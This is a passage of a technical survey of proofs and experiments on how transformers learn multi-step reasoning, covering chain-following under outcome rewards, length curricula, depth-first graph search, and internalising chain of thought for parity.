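Training favours the direct walk because the model sometimes switches chains early in training, and every extra step is another chance to switch. If the risk is 1 percent per step, a ten-step walk stays on its chain 90 percent of the time, and a 500-step walk less than 1 percent of the time. The proof therefore needs a model that sometimes switches chains at the start. A model that wandered but never switched would already get full reward, so training would not change it.

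Ran-Milo and colleagues turn this into a proof by treating the rollout as a Markov chain, a random walk whose next move depends only on where it is now. The vertex names are arbitrary and the initial weights treat them all alike, so the probabilities of forward, backward and switch steps describe the entire walk. Let $h$ be the chance that a rollout from a given start contains at least one long jump, meaning a move that changes the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the walk is equally likely to finish on either chain. The chance of success is therefore

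$$S=(1-h)\,S_{\text{no jump}}+\tfrac12h .$$

As a simple example, suppose each step goes forward with probability 0.6 and is a long jump otherwise. The probability of success from a start $k$ steps before the end is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.6)^k$.

| Steps to the end | Chance of success | Gain in success per extra point of forward probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 53.9% | 0.32 points |
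| 20 | 50.002% | 0.0006 points |
| 50 | 50% | 0.0000000003 points |

Easy examples supply nearly all of the gradient, and hard ones supply practically none until the model already walks well. Both theorems follow from this. Let $n$ be the number of vertices in each chain. If a fixed share $c$ of the training examples start within a constant distance of the end, the model takes forward steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, from any starting point, after a training time of order

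$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, such as a tenth, the model's rollouts barely change from initialization for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

The $n^2$ bound holds for a fixed error per step. Walking a chain of length $n$ without a mistake requires an error of about $1/n$ per step, which raises the bound to order $n^4$, still polynomial rather than exponential.

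### What the proof takes for granted

The theorems concern a single attention layer without softmax, trained by gradient flow on exact averages. Training changes only the attention weights. The value matrix is fixed and records the two endpoints of each arrow. The initial weights treat all vertices alike, and a mask rules out certain outputs.

The most important assumption is that, even before this training, the model's first step is forward more often than backward, by a margin that doesn't shrink as the chains get longer. Ran-Milo and colleagues call this a weak preference, but it is a real skill. With 100 vertices per chain, a model choosing at random would pick the right next vertex about once in 200 attempts, while a model with a margin of 0.1 picks it at least once in ten.

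Small experiments relaxed most of these conditions. One-layer models started from almost-zero weights, and both matrices were trained on sampled rollouts. The models solved 99 to 100 percent of puzzles with chains of 4, 8 and 12 vertices, and 94 percent of all solutions at length 12 were direct walks. The initial preference therefore doesn't seem necessary on short chains, where random choice finds the next vertex often enough.

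### Easy problems in a language model

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested how easy training examples affect two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each problem defines 15 variables through shuffled equations such as `x_8 = (x_12 + x_14 − 1) mod 2`, and a variable may depend on two others. Difficulty is the length of the longest path from a given value to the target. The reward depends on the final answer and on a required output format. The researchers tested every model on the same 1,000 problems, all of the greatest difficulty.

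| Difficulty of the training problems | Qwen, correct | Llama, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels mixed | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Mixed, without the hardest third | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Every answer is 0 or 1, so guessing gets 50 percent. Training on the hardest problems taught the models essentially nothing. These figures compare training sets with one another and with guessing, not with the models before training. A mixture might also help just because it is more varied, so Ran-Milo and colleagues compared two sets with three difficulty levels each. Qwen reached 96.8 percent after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but again 52.9 percent after training on levels 13, 14 and 15.

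Ran-Milo and colleagues report, though, that a language model trained only on very simple examples also fails on the hardest ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used ordinary integers and unbranched chains, Qwen models trained on chains of up to 14, nine and four steps solved 95.7, 80.6 and 1.2 percent of 14-step problems, respectively. The model trained on chains of up to four steps had mastered its training task, but it followed the output format only 7 percent of the time on the 14-step problems.

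The theorem has no such limit, since $c$ may equal 1. A one-layer model trained on walks of at most four steps solved every 11-step walk in the test. That model has no positional encoding and applies the same rule at every step. A language model can also learn behavior that depends on how much it has already written, such as when to stop, which may be why it needs some longer examples.

Ran-Milo and colleagues used another language model to check 100 correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies. It classified 98 of them as tracing the chain back from the target and then calculating forward. But the model that produced the solutions had already been tuned to follow instructions and may well have been able to use this procedure before the reward training. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the one-layer experiments that a model can discover the procedure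 through reward training.

### Why the gaps between levels matter

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Yu Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer trained on state tracking with reward only for the final answer. The feed-forward layer is frozen and already applies every operation correctly. As in the 2025 analysis, it has one neuron for each pair of operation and state, which activates when both are present. Attention starts out evenly spread, and the model has to learn which operation belongs to which step.

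This set-up has a critical length, determined by the largest score the frozen layer can give. That score is $C\log d$, where $d$ is the number of possible states and $C$ is a constant. If the right operation gets a share $A$ of the attention, the correct next state has an unnormalized softmax weight of $d^{\,CA}$. Before training, $A=1/L$ in a chain of length $L$, so each of the $L$ operations in the puzzle gives its candidate state a weight of $d^{\,C/L}$. The remaining states have a weight of 1 each, or about $d$ in total. The candidates therefore have most of the weight when $L$ is below $C$, but when $L$ is well above $C$ the other states do, and the model guesses among all the states.

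With $d=10{,}000$ and $C=4$, the model almost always applies one of the two given operations in a two-step chain, so it follows the chain correctly a quarter of the time. In a ten-step chain, it gets each step right 0.4 percent of the time and all ten right about once in $10^{24}$ rollouts, but it reaches the correct final answer by luck once in 10,000 rollouts.

Yu Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that outcome rewards teach chains of length up to $C$. For chains longer than $2C$, the gradient at the start is exponentially small in the chain's length. Supervised training on written steps avoids this problem because each step has its own loss, so the model can learn without first getting the whole chain right.

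The proof for short chains also requires operations whose order matters. If the operations were additions, applying +3 before +1 would give the same total as the correct order and earn the same reward. The theorem therefore assumes a non-commutative group in which wrong orders almost never lead to the right state.

Adding short chains to the training set gets the model past the barrier. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an arbitrary wrong one. For a chain of length $L$, the gradient is proportional to

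$$\Delta^{L}\,(1-\Delta).$$

The gradient is tiny while the model is poor, because $\Delta$ is raised to the power $L$, and tiny again once the model is nearly perfect. Short chains become learnable first. Learning them sharpens the attention weights that longer chains also use, until $\Delta^L$ is no longer negligible for the next length. Yu Huang and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit curriculum, because the training set mixes all lengths throughout rather than introducing them on a schedule.

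How well training on several chain lengths works depends on the ratio between neighbouring lengths. If the ratio is small, the model starts to improve on the next length while the previous one still provides a strong gradient. If the ratio is large, the model is almost perfect on the shorter chains long before its attention is sharp enough for the longer ones, and only the tiny error left on the shorter chains provides a gradient. Success on the longer chains then stays near zero for a long time before rising quickly.

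With $C=4$, and leaving out logarithms and a factor common to both cases, the plateau grows like $d^{\,3}$ when the ratio is very large and at most like $d^{\,1/3}$ when each length is double the one before. For 10,000 states, $d^{\,3}$ is a trillion and $d^{\,1/3}$ is about 22. "Very large" here means growing without limit as $d$ grows, so the theorem doesn't give a ratio at which smooth progress ends.

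Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a model can learn quickly from a training set of only very easy and very hard examples. This is consistent with the state-tracking results because the two settings have different kinds of easy examples. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' setting, easy examples contain both chains in full but start near the end, so the model learns to find the right arrow among as many irrelevant ones as in a hard example. In state tracking, a short chain comes with a short list of operations, and attention that is focused enough for that list becomes diluted on a longer one.

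### Multiplication with more and more digits

Yu Huang and colleagues (2026) first checked the theory on a one-layer model with 96 states. When trained on chains of a single length, the model learned 5-step chains but not 15-step or 45-step ones. When all three lengths were mixed, progress on each length led to progress on the next. When only 5-step and 35-step chains were mixed, success on the longer chains stayed near zero. The experiment used additions, which the theorem excludes, but Huang and colleagues argue that the shortcuts additions allow matter little for chains of five or more steps.

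They then trained two language models with GRPO to multiply pairs of $N$-digit numbers, rewarding only an exact final product. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers, its accuracy passed 90 percent within 100 updates. When it trained on only five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers when trained on each length separately, and it generalized to numbers of up to nine digits.

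In the mixtures, the smaller model trained either on every length from 3 to 9 digits or only on 3, 6 and 9. The larger model trained on either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. When the lengths were closely spaced, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the next shorter one, and the model eventually solved some of the longest problems. When they were widely spaced, accuracy on the longest trained length stayed at zero.

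The smaller model gives the cleaner comparison because its two mixtures have the same hardest level. For the larger model, the hardest problems in the widely spaced mixture are also much harder. The model succeeded at the step from 6 to 10 digits, a ratio of 1.7, and failed at the step from 10 to 18, a ratio of 1.8. Since those ratios are so close, the failure may have more to do with the length of the calculation than with the gap.

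*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reaches a compatible conclusion from controlled experiments, finding that feedback helps most on problems that are challenging but still within the model's reach.

### When the reward favours a wrong step

Easy problems don't help if the right step fails to improve the odds of success. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse this case with a more abstract model. At each of $S$ steps it selects one of several ready-made skills, and training changes only the probabilities of selecting them. For each skill they define a task-advantage ratio,

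$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{skill selected})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{skill not selected})}.$$

Training makes the skill more likely at that step if $\rho > 1$ and less likely if $\rho < 1$. This restates the earlier comparison between rewarded rollouts and all rollouts.

If the right skill has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ at every step, and the wrong skills' ratios stay below 1, training finds the correct sequence in a number of updates proportional to $(1+1/\alpha)S^2$. The right skill has such an advantage when getting some of the steps right raises the chance of success. For example, if each wrong choice halves that chance, $\alpha$ is at least 1, however long the chain is.

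Parity shows the opposite, because counting almost the right set of bits predicts the answer no better than guessing. If a model starts by choosing at random which of $d$ bits to count, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about two in a billion for 30 bits. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* avoids this kind of obstacle by also rewarding the intermediate steps.

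The quadratic bound counts only training updates and leaves out failed attempts, because Barzilai and colleagues let the model retry each problem until it succeeds and train only on the success. In the example where a wrong choice halves the chance of success, a model that starts with a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly at each step solves a 50-step chain with probability $0.75^{50}$, so it would need nearly two million attempts on average for its first success. Once failed attempts are counted, the method faces the same barrier that Yu Huang and colleagues (2026) find for long chains.

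A poor starting model can also learn the wrong steps permanently. In one of Barzilai's examples, the model writes 1 or 2 twice. Writing 1, 1 always earns the reward, writing 2, 2 earns it half the time, and mixed answers earn nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of writing 1 at each step. An answer that starts with 1 earns the reward with probability $p$, and one that starts with 2 earns it with probability $(1-p)/2$. The first is larger only when $p$ is above one third. If $p$ starts below that, training drives the model towards 2, 2, and it ends up with half the possible reward. The model earns rewards often throughout training and is capable of always writing 1, 1, but while $p$ is below one third, each small increase in $p$ lowers the average reward.

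A reward for the final answer alone reinforces any steps that make a right answer more likely, even if the steps are wrong. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that, in language models, such rewards do not ensure that the written reasoning influences the answer, or that a reader could work out the answer from it.

| Analysis | In place before training | What training learns | What makes long chains learnable |
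|---|---|---|---|
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | A preference for forward steps | To follow the arrows reliably | Examples that start near the end |
| Yu Huang and colleagues (2026) | A perfect one-step rule | Which operation to retrieve | Short chains and small gaps |
| Barzilai and colleagues | A set of fixed skills | Which skill to use at each step | An advantage for every right step |

Barzilai's model has separate weights for each step and trains on a single length, so it cannot transfer anything from short chains to long ones. The models in the other two analyses use the same weights for every step, which is why easy problems are so valuable.

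### New abilities or better selection?

Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards give a language model new abilities or only make it use existing ones more reliably. The usual evidence is pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Yue et al. (2025) found that reward training often raises pass@1, but that the original model matches or beats the trained one when $k$ is large. Setlur and Kumar similarly found that training on final answers rarely helped a model solve problems that the original model had failed in many attempts, and that rewards for intermediate progress did better.

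Cai and colleagues compared five language models before and after standard reward training and found that average pass@256 fell by half a point. When they instead chose problems near the limit of each model's ability and added a teacher's worked solutions for 20 problems in each of three rounds, it rose by 9.8 points over the original models. This shows that training can extend what a model can solve, but not that reward alone can do so, because the teacher supplied steps.

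Pass@$k$ is an imperfect measure of ability, because a right answer may come from wrong reasoning. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23 percent of the time. On the binary equations that Ran-Milo and colleagues used, a few random guesses would usually include the right answer.

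In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Siyu Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reward training to raise the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the original model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4 percent of the tokens and brought accuracy to 18.4 percent. Forcing only the original model's first word to be "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent.

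The original model could evidently do most of the work once something else made a few decisions for it. But those decisions were not easy to get from the model itself. Using its own top choice at the same kind of position gave only 14.7 percent, and a sampling method that favours its more probable solutions gave no improvement on these problems. Each borrowed token also changes everything the original model writes afterwards, so the 4 percent of tokens that were borrowed can account for a much larger share of the reasoning.

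The three theories assume basic skills from the start, so they cannot settle whether a reward creates new ones. Barzilai and colleagues justify assuming that skills are fixed by citing the evidence that reward training mainly selects among existing skills, so their theorem isn't independent support for that view.

Yet the proofs show that combining old skills can produce chains that the original model would never have sampled in practice. In the ten-step example with 10,000 states, the model initially has a one in $10^{24}$ chance of producing a correct chain, and training on a suitable mixture of lengths makes a correct chain almost certain. The long problems supply no useful signal at first, but training on shorter ones improves the shared weights until the long ones do. A model can therefore learn to solve a problem on which every attempt initially fails, as long as the training set contains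 easier problems that need the same steps.

In small experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues, a one-layer model learned to follow the arrows from the outcome reward alone, which goes further than any of the theorems. The model started with weights close to zero and gave every possible output nearly the same probability, so it had no existing skill for the reward to select. The chains had at most 12 vertices, and training took 300 passes through a million examples.

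## What changes when the puzzle requires search?

In a LEGO chain, only one clause builds on the current variable, so a model that retrieves it cannot take a wrong step. Someone proving a theorem or finding a route often has several possible next steps and learns that one leads nowhere only by trying it. They must then go back and remember what they have already tried. Yang and colleagues added branches to the puzzle in 2025 but let the model avoid choosing between them, whereas in a paper from November 2026 the model has to choose.

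### Reversing a path in a tree

Yang and colleagues (2025) give a transformer the edges of a tree in random order, together with the root and a goal. A small example has five nodes:

```
A → B, A → C, B → D, B → E        root: A    goal: E
```

The backward task only requires chaining from the goal to the root: E, B, A. The forward task requires the path A, B, E, but the edges at A don't show whether B or C is the better move. The model therefore writes the backward path first and then reverses it. Each written step is a pair of nodes with a marker for the current stage.

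| Step | Pair | Stage marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, B | backward |
| 2 | B, A | backward |
| 3 | A, B | forward |
| 4 | B, E | forward |

The model has one layer with two attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with separate weights. One head finds the next pair by selecting an item with the current node in second place and swapping its two nodes. At step 4 the current node is B, which is second in both the original edge `A → B` and the written pair E, B. The stage marker determines which one the head selects. The head gives more weight to the original edges in the backward stage, and to the pairs written during that stage once the forward stage begins. Step 4 is in the forward stage, so the head selects E, B and writes B, E.

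The other head writes the marker. The input contains an item for the root, with a blank in first place and the marker "forward". Each item in the context gets one point for having a blank and one for matching the current node. During the backward stage, an item also gains about a quarter of a point if its marker is "backward" and loses about a quarter if its marker is "forward". While the current node is B, the root item scores 0.75 and the best "backward" items score 1.25, so the head keeps writing "backward". When the path reaches A, the root item also matches the current node and scores 1.75, so the head switches to "forward".

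Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent, starting from zero weights, finds these attention patterns by training on correct traces for perfect binary trees of a single depth. After enough training, the model also solves trees of other shapes and depths in a rollout, provided their node names appeared in training. Larger trees and longer paths may require longer training. In an experiment with training trees of depth 3, the error also approached zero on 1,024 random trees whose nodes had up to three children.

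The two heads' roles are partly built in, because fixed matrices make one head output swapped pairs and the other output markers. Training only determines where each head attends. The model also never searches, because working backwards from the goal involves no choices. In a general directed graph, working backwards can involve choices too, because a node can have several parents.

### Depth-first search

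Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study directed graphs that may contain cycles and dead ends. Their model carries out depth-first search, a standard procedure with a simple rule. If the current node has a child that the search hasn't visited, move to it. Otherwise, go back to the node from which the search first entered the current one. For example, take the start a and the target e in this graph:

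```
a → b, a → c, b → d, d → a, c → e
```

| Current node | Unvisited children | Move |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | forward to b |
| b | d | forward to d |
| d | none | back to b |
| b | none | back to a |
| a | c | forward to c |
| c | e | forward to e |

The written trace is `a b d b a c e`. The search takes six moves to reach a target two steps away because it tried b first. Without a record of visited nodes, it could keep revisiting a, b and d forever. The written steps serve as that record, and the model rereads them before every move.

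Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer whose last layer has one head for forward moves and one for backtracking. The forward head adds 2 points to each child of the current node and subtracts 2 points from a node each time it occurs in the trace. Suppose node a has children b and c, and the search returns to a after b has occurred twice and c has not occurred. Then b has −2 points and c has 2. A ReLU sets negative scores to zero.

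The backtracking head attends to the moves into and out of the current node. For each move, it adds a point to the node the move left and subtracts a point from the node it entered. On the second visit to b, those moves are a to b, b to d and d to b. The points for d cancel, which leaves one point for a. The parent is therefore always available as a next move, but any unvisited child scores 2 points to the parent's 1.

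### Why one layer is not enough

The prompt lists each edge's source and target as separate tokens, so a single attention layer computes the weight on a target before that token has received any information about its source. With two layers, the first can copy each source onto the token after it, and the second can then look up edges by their source.

Ma and Sojoudi compare one-layer and two-layer transformers by representation size, which they define as the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the number of bits per entry. On dense graphs with $N$ nodes, one layer needs a representation size of at least order $N^2$, while two layers need only about $N\log N$.

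The lower bound comes from a problem about sending messages. Alice has a list of $M$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must use it to work out the $i$-th bit. Since Alice doesn't know $i$, her message must contain about $M$ bits.

Alice and Bob can turn this into a graph with $M$ edges. Each of Alice's bits determines which of two possible nodes an edge points to. Bob makes the $i$-th edge the only one that starts at node q, so a transformer that correctly outputs the child of q reveals Alice's $i$-th bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output at q comes from sums over all tokens. Alice controls the target tokens, and their contributions don't depend on Bob's number, so she can add them up and send him the totals. Bob then adds the contributions from the other tokens and computes the model's answer.

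The length of Alice's message is proportional to the representation size, so the representation size must be at least of order $M$. A graph with 100 nodes can have up to 1,089 edges of this kind, and this maximum grows with $N^2$.

Representation size measures how much information one layer of attention can deliver to a single position, not the number of weights or the running time. Both the one-layer and two-layer models may use matrices with about $N^2$ entries, and the prompt for a dense graph is also about $N^2$ tokens long. The two-layer model's representation size can't be much smaller with this method, because recording which of the $N$ nodes have been visited means distinguishing $2^N$ possibilities, which takes $N$ bits.

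The result also depends on the input format. If each edge were one token with separate slots for source and target, one layer could match the source and return the target. Yang and colleagues (2025) use such a format for trees, and Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) use one for LEGO clauses, which is why one layer is enough in their proofs.

### Looking ahead

More layers can spare the search some dead ends. Suppose the network has stored, for each node, which others are within $r$ steps. If x is within $r$ steps of c, and y is within $r$ steps of x, then y is within $2r$ steps of c. One layer can combine the stored sets for all nodes at once, which doubles the distance they cover. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with $k\ge3$ layers can look ahead

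$$L=1+2^{\,k-3}$$

steps, counting the step to the child.

| Layers | Steps ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 33 |
| 10 | 129 |

In the example, three layers are enough to determine that c leads to e in one more step and b doesn't, so the trace shrinks to `a c e`.

The test determines only whether the target is within range of a child, not which child is nearest to the target. If u leads both to the target and to v, and v also leads to the target, the model may go through v. Ma and Sojoudi calculate the worst case for a stronger rule that always picks the child in range that is nearest to the target. With 100 reachable nodes, the shortest path can be as little as 1 percent of the length of the search when $L=1$, and 21 percent when $L=33$. They don't show that their transformer can follow this stronger rule. Their construction also lets every token attend to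 later ones, unlike models that generate text.

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) provide separate evidence that training can produce a similar method. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, they trained small transformers to name the next node on a path to a target. They traced how information moved through the trained networks and found that successive layers merged sets of reachable nodes. But as the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models didn't fix this. Learning from depth-first traces required only a constant number of layers but also became harder on larger graphs.

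The training graphs can determine which method a network learns. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, study a simplified transformer with $L$ layers that can test whether nodes are connected in graphs up to $3^L$ steps across. The model learns this general method if most of its training graphs are within that limit. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a shortcut based on how many edges each node has.

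### Learning to search from one graph

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search through gradient flow, and they provide computer-checked proofs of their theorems. They fix the first layer and the rules by which the second layer's two heads add and subtract points. They train only the key-query matrices, four $N\times N$ tables that determine how strongly each head attends to each token. With 16 nodes, these tables contain 1,024 weights.

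In every training example, a short chain leads to a hub whose several children are all dead ends, and the target can't be reached. The model learns from a correct trace that enters the hub, visits each child in turn, and then goes back up the chain. Only the names differ between examples, and the loss averages over every possible assignment of names.

This averaging makes the curriculum permutation-symmetric, meaning no name has a special role. If each table starts with one value for matching names and another for different names, it keeps that form throughout training. The proof can then track eight numbers instead of 1,024 weights.

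After training for time $t$, the softmax weight of an unvisited child grows like $t^2$ and that of the parent like $t$, while the weights of irrelevant nodes stay bounded. Ignoring constants, at $t=1{,}000$ the weights would be 1,000,000 for an unvisited child, 1,000 for the parent and 1 for an irrelevant node. The model therefore learns both priorities in the rule, preferring an unvisited child to the parent and the parent to everything else. Backtracking to the root improves slightly more slowly because the training trace never includes it.

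The guarantee covers every directed graph with the same number of nodes and every valid trace, even though training used only one graph shape. One shape is enough because the rule depends only on the current node's children, its parent and the nodes already visited. This also relies on the fixed parts of the network, which already subtract visited nodes and cancel completed detours. The guarantee doesn't extend to graphs with more nodes, because the network's width depends on $N$.

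Like the theorem on longer chains, the bound covers rollouts. If the loss over a whole trace totals 0.01, the model follows a valid search from start to finish at least 99 percent of the time. But the bound applies only when all earlier moves are valid, so it doesn't describe how the model would recover from an illegal one.

Ma and Sojoudi trained the model on graphs with 16 nodes and tested it on 64,325 search states, mostly from 300 random graphs. The weights grew at almost exactly the predicted rates. Choosing the highest-scoring move gave correct backtracking after about 100 updates and correct forward moves in most situations after about 800. The exception was a node with both an unvisited child and an edge back to its parent. There, both heads raise the parent's score, and the model needed about 400,000 updates to score the child higher every time. These states made up 9 percent of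 the test, so average accuracy would have been high long before the model had learned the full rule.

### Imitating a search or discovering one

Ma and Sojoudi's model learns by imitating training traces that show when to move forward, when to turn back and where to go. The theorem therefore explains how a network can extract a general rule from demonstrations, but not how it could arrive at depth-first search without them.

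Reward training can teach a model to search under favourable conditions. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) place a model at the root of a hidden tree. It observes only the current node and whether that node is the goal, a wrong leaf or neither. It can move up to the parent or down to any child, and it receives a reward only for reaching the goal. As in the two-chain task, the model gets no demonstrations of the right steps.

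Training on trees of depth 1 teaches the model to leave a wrong leaf and not to try the same child twice. The only inner node in these trees is the root, so the model doesn't learn to leave an inner node whose children have all failed. With three children per node, its success rate on trees of depth 4 is therefore only of order 1 in 27. Further training on trees of depth 2 teaches it this step, after which it provably succeeds on trees up to a chosen maximum depth. The proof assumes that all but one of the weight matrices are frozen during this second stage.

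The environment helps the model a great deal. An episode ends if the model repeats an action at the same node, so a model that leaves a branch too early can never enter it again. Under these rules, depth-first search is the only strategy that always finds the goal, though the model can try a node's children in any order. Yang and colleagues (2026) show that reward can lead a transformer to a search procedure it has never seen, but their setting rules out the other reliable strategies.

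Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that a model trained only on shortest paths, which contain no wrong turns, fails to learn efficient backtracking. A model trained with an outcome reward can learn it, and another model can then learn it by imitating that model's traces. Ma and Sojoudi's traces also include dead ends, so both results suggest that imitation can teach backtracking if the demonstrations include it.

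### Dead ends are not mistakes

A depth-first search can enter a dead end without making an error, because every move follows the rule. When a node has no unvisited children, that is a clear signal to turn back. A reasoning model that revises a calculation often has no such signal. It has to detect that a step it wrote doesn't follow, or give up an approach it could still continue.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) similarly describes earlier work on a number puzzle as mainly teaching a model to copy depth-first search, rather than to correct its own errors. It reports that adding artificial errors to the training data did not produce self-correction either. One possible reason is that a model's own mistakes differ from the inserted ones.

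Reward training seems to have more effect on when a language model backtracks than on how often. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared models on 80 problems with 100 attempts each. Reward training left the total amount of backtracking about the same, but the model backtracked more in correct attempts and less in incorrect ones. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reduced backtracking in both. The theorems about graph search don't predict the shift under reward training, because their models backtrack only when the rule requires it.

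Models can also revise their answers without writing out steps. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason by updating hidden vectors instead. In 32 percent of cases, the model settled on one answer for several updates and then switched to another. In 72 percent of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The mechanism in Ma and Sojoudi's proof depends on a written trace of what the search has tried, so it cannot explain how these models change their answers.

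## Can a model learn the steps and then stop writing them?

Developers can train a model to work without writing out its steps. In implicit chain of thought, they start training with written steps and remove them in stages, until the model has to answer immediately and do in its layers the computation it used to write out. Deng et al. (2024) introduced this method and used it to teach language models multiplication. Two proofs from 2026 show that it can work for parity, which gradient descent can learn efficiently with written steps but not from final answers alone. Another method, continuous chain of thought, keeps the steps but represents them as vectors instead of tokens.

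### Removing one level at a time

Yixiao Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a transformer with several layers can absorb a tree of two-bit steps. They write the bits as +1 and −1, so parity is a product, and assume that the number of secret bits, $k$, is a power of two. Suppose eight secret bits in a longer string have these values:

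−1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1

The four pair products are −1, +1, +1 and −1. Multiplying these in pairs gives −1 and −1, and the product of those two is the answer, +1. The chain has seven steps, including the answer.

Deng's method removes one step at a time, which takes $k-1$ stages for $k$ secret bits. Yixiao Huang and colleagues (2026) remove a whole level of the tree at once, so they need only $\log_2 k$ stages. Eight secret bits take three stages instead of seven, and 1,024 take ten instead of 1,023. A zero replaces each removed step, so the sequence stays the same length.

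| Stage | Steps still visible | Layer that learns | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All seven | 1 | The four pair products |
| 2 | Both four-bit products and the answer | 2 | The two four-bit products |
| 3 | The answer | 3 | The answer |

In stage 2 the pair products are blank, but layer 1 has learned to compute them and puts its results in the blank positions. Layer 2 only has to learn which of those results to combine. Layer 3 does the same with the results of layer 2. The finished model receives the input bits and seven blanks and gives the answer in a single pass.

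Each layer learns in one large update, much as in Kim and Suzuki's proof for a one-layer transformer. The training procedure then rounds every attention score to a whole number. After rounding, the positions of the two values to be multiplied have equal positive scores, and all other positions have a score of zero. As in Kim and Suzuki's proof, a fixed function turns the average of the two values into their product.

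This function is flat at −1, 0 and +1, the three possible averages, so it shrinks small errors. In the version used for the experiments, $-\cos(\pi t)$, an error of 0.01 in the average becomes an error of about 0.0005 in the product. The flatness also makes the gradient nearly zero in layers that have finished learning. Rounding removes what remains, so later stages leave those layers unchanged.

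The theorem covers inputs of $n$ bits, $k$ of which are secret, where $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$. A transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers learns the parity of the secret bits almost perfectly if each stage of training uses a fresh batch of order $n^{2+\epsilon}$ examples, for any constant $\epsilon > 0$. The total is of order $n^{2+\epsilon}\log k$ examples.

The guarantee holds only for sufficiently large $n$. The rounded score on the two correct positions is about $n^{\epsilon/16}$. With $\epsilon=1$, these positions get more attention than all the others combined only when the input reaches about $10^{29}$ bits. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers that length but requires more examples.

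An experiment with a four-layer version of the same simplified transformer and 16 secret bits out of 30 provides evidence for ordinary sizes. The loss jumped at the start of each new stage, when the next layer was still untrained, and soon fell back to nearly zero. After 500 updates in each of the four stages, accuracy reached 100 percent, and every layer attended to the right two positions.

### What the model didn't have to learn

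Yixiao Huang and colleagues (2026) decide in advance which layer handles which level. Fixed gates let layer 1 write only in the positions of the pair products, layer 2 only in those of the four-bit products, and so on. A mask also stops each position from attending to its own level or higher ones. Without the gates, attention spread evenly over random bits would give an average near zero, the fixed function would turn that into almost −1 everywhere, and these near-identical values would drown out the signal in later layers. With the gates in place, training only has to find the right pairs. Ordinary reasoning problems don't come with such a tree, so a developer would need some other way to decide which steps to remove together.

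The gates also make removing the steps unimportant, because a layer's output replaces whatever was in its positions. The next layer reads the same values whether those steps were visible or blank. The written steps matter because they provide labels for each layer, and the model never learns to write the whole chain first.

In the other proof, it does. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a running tally of the secret bits, written as 0 and 1, and a one-layer transformer without softmax. The layer computes a weighted sum of the tokens so far and applies a fixed zigzag function, which equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. After the first phase of training, the model provably writes every entry of the tally correctly in a rollout.

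Training then removes the entries one at a time from the start of the tally, and the model must go straight from the input to the first entry that remains. The first entry is a copy of the first secret bit, so a weight of 1 on that bit is enough. When the second entry becomes the target, the model only needs to add a weight of 1 on the second secret bit, because the zigzag function turns the sum of the two bits into their parity. Each later phase adds another bit. By the end, the sum counts all the secret bits that are 1, and the function determines whether the count is odd.

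This takes $k$ phases, each with slightly more than order $n^3$ examples, and the result is exact for every input. The result also shows that parity doesn't require $\log_2 k$ layers. The theorem of Yixiao Huang and colleagues (2026) uses that many because its fixed function can multiply only two values at a time, while the zigzag function handles up to $k$ at once.

### Steps made of vectors

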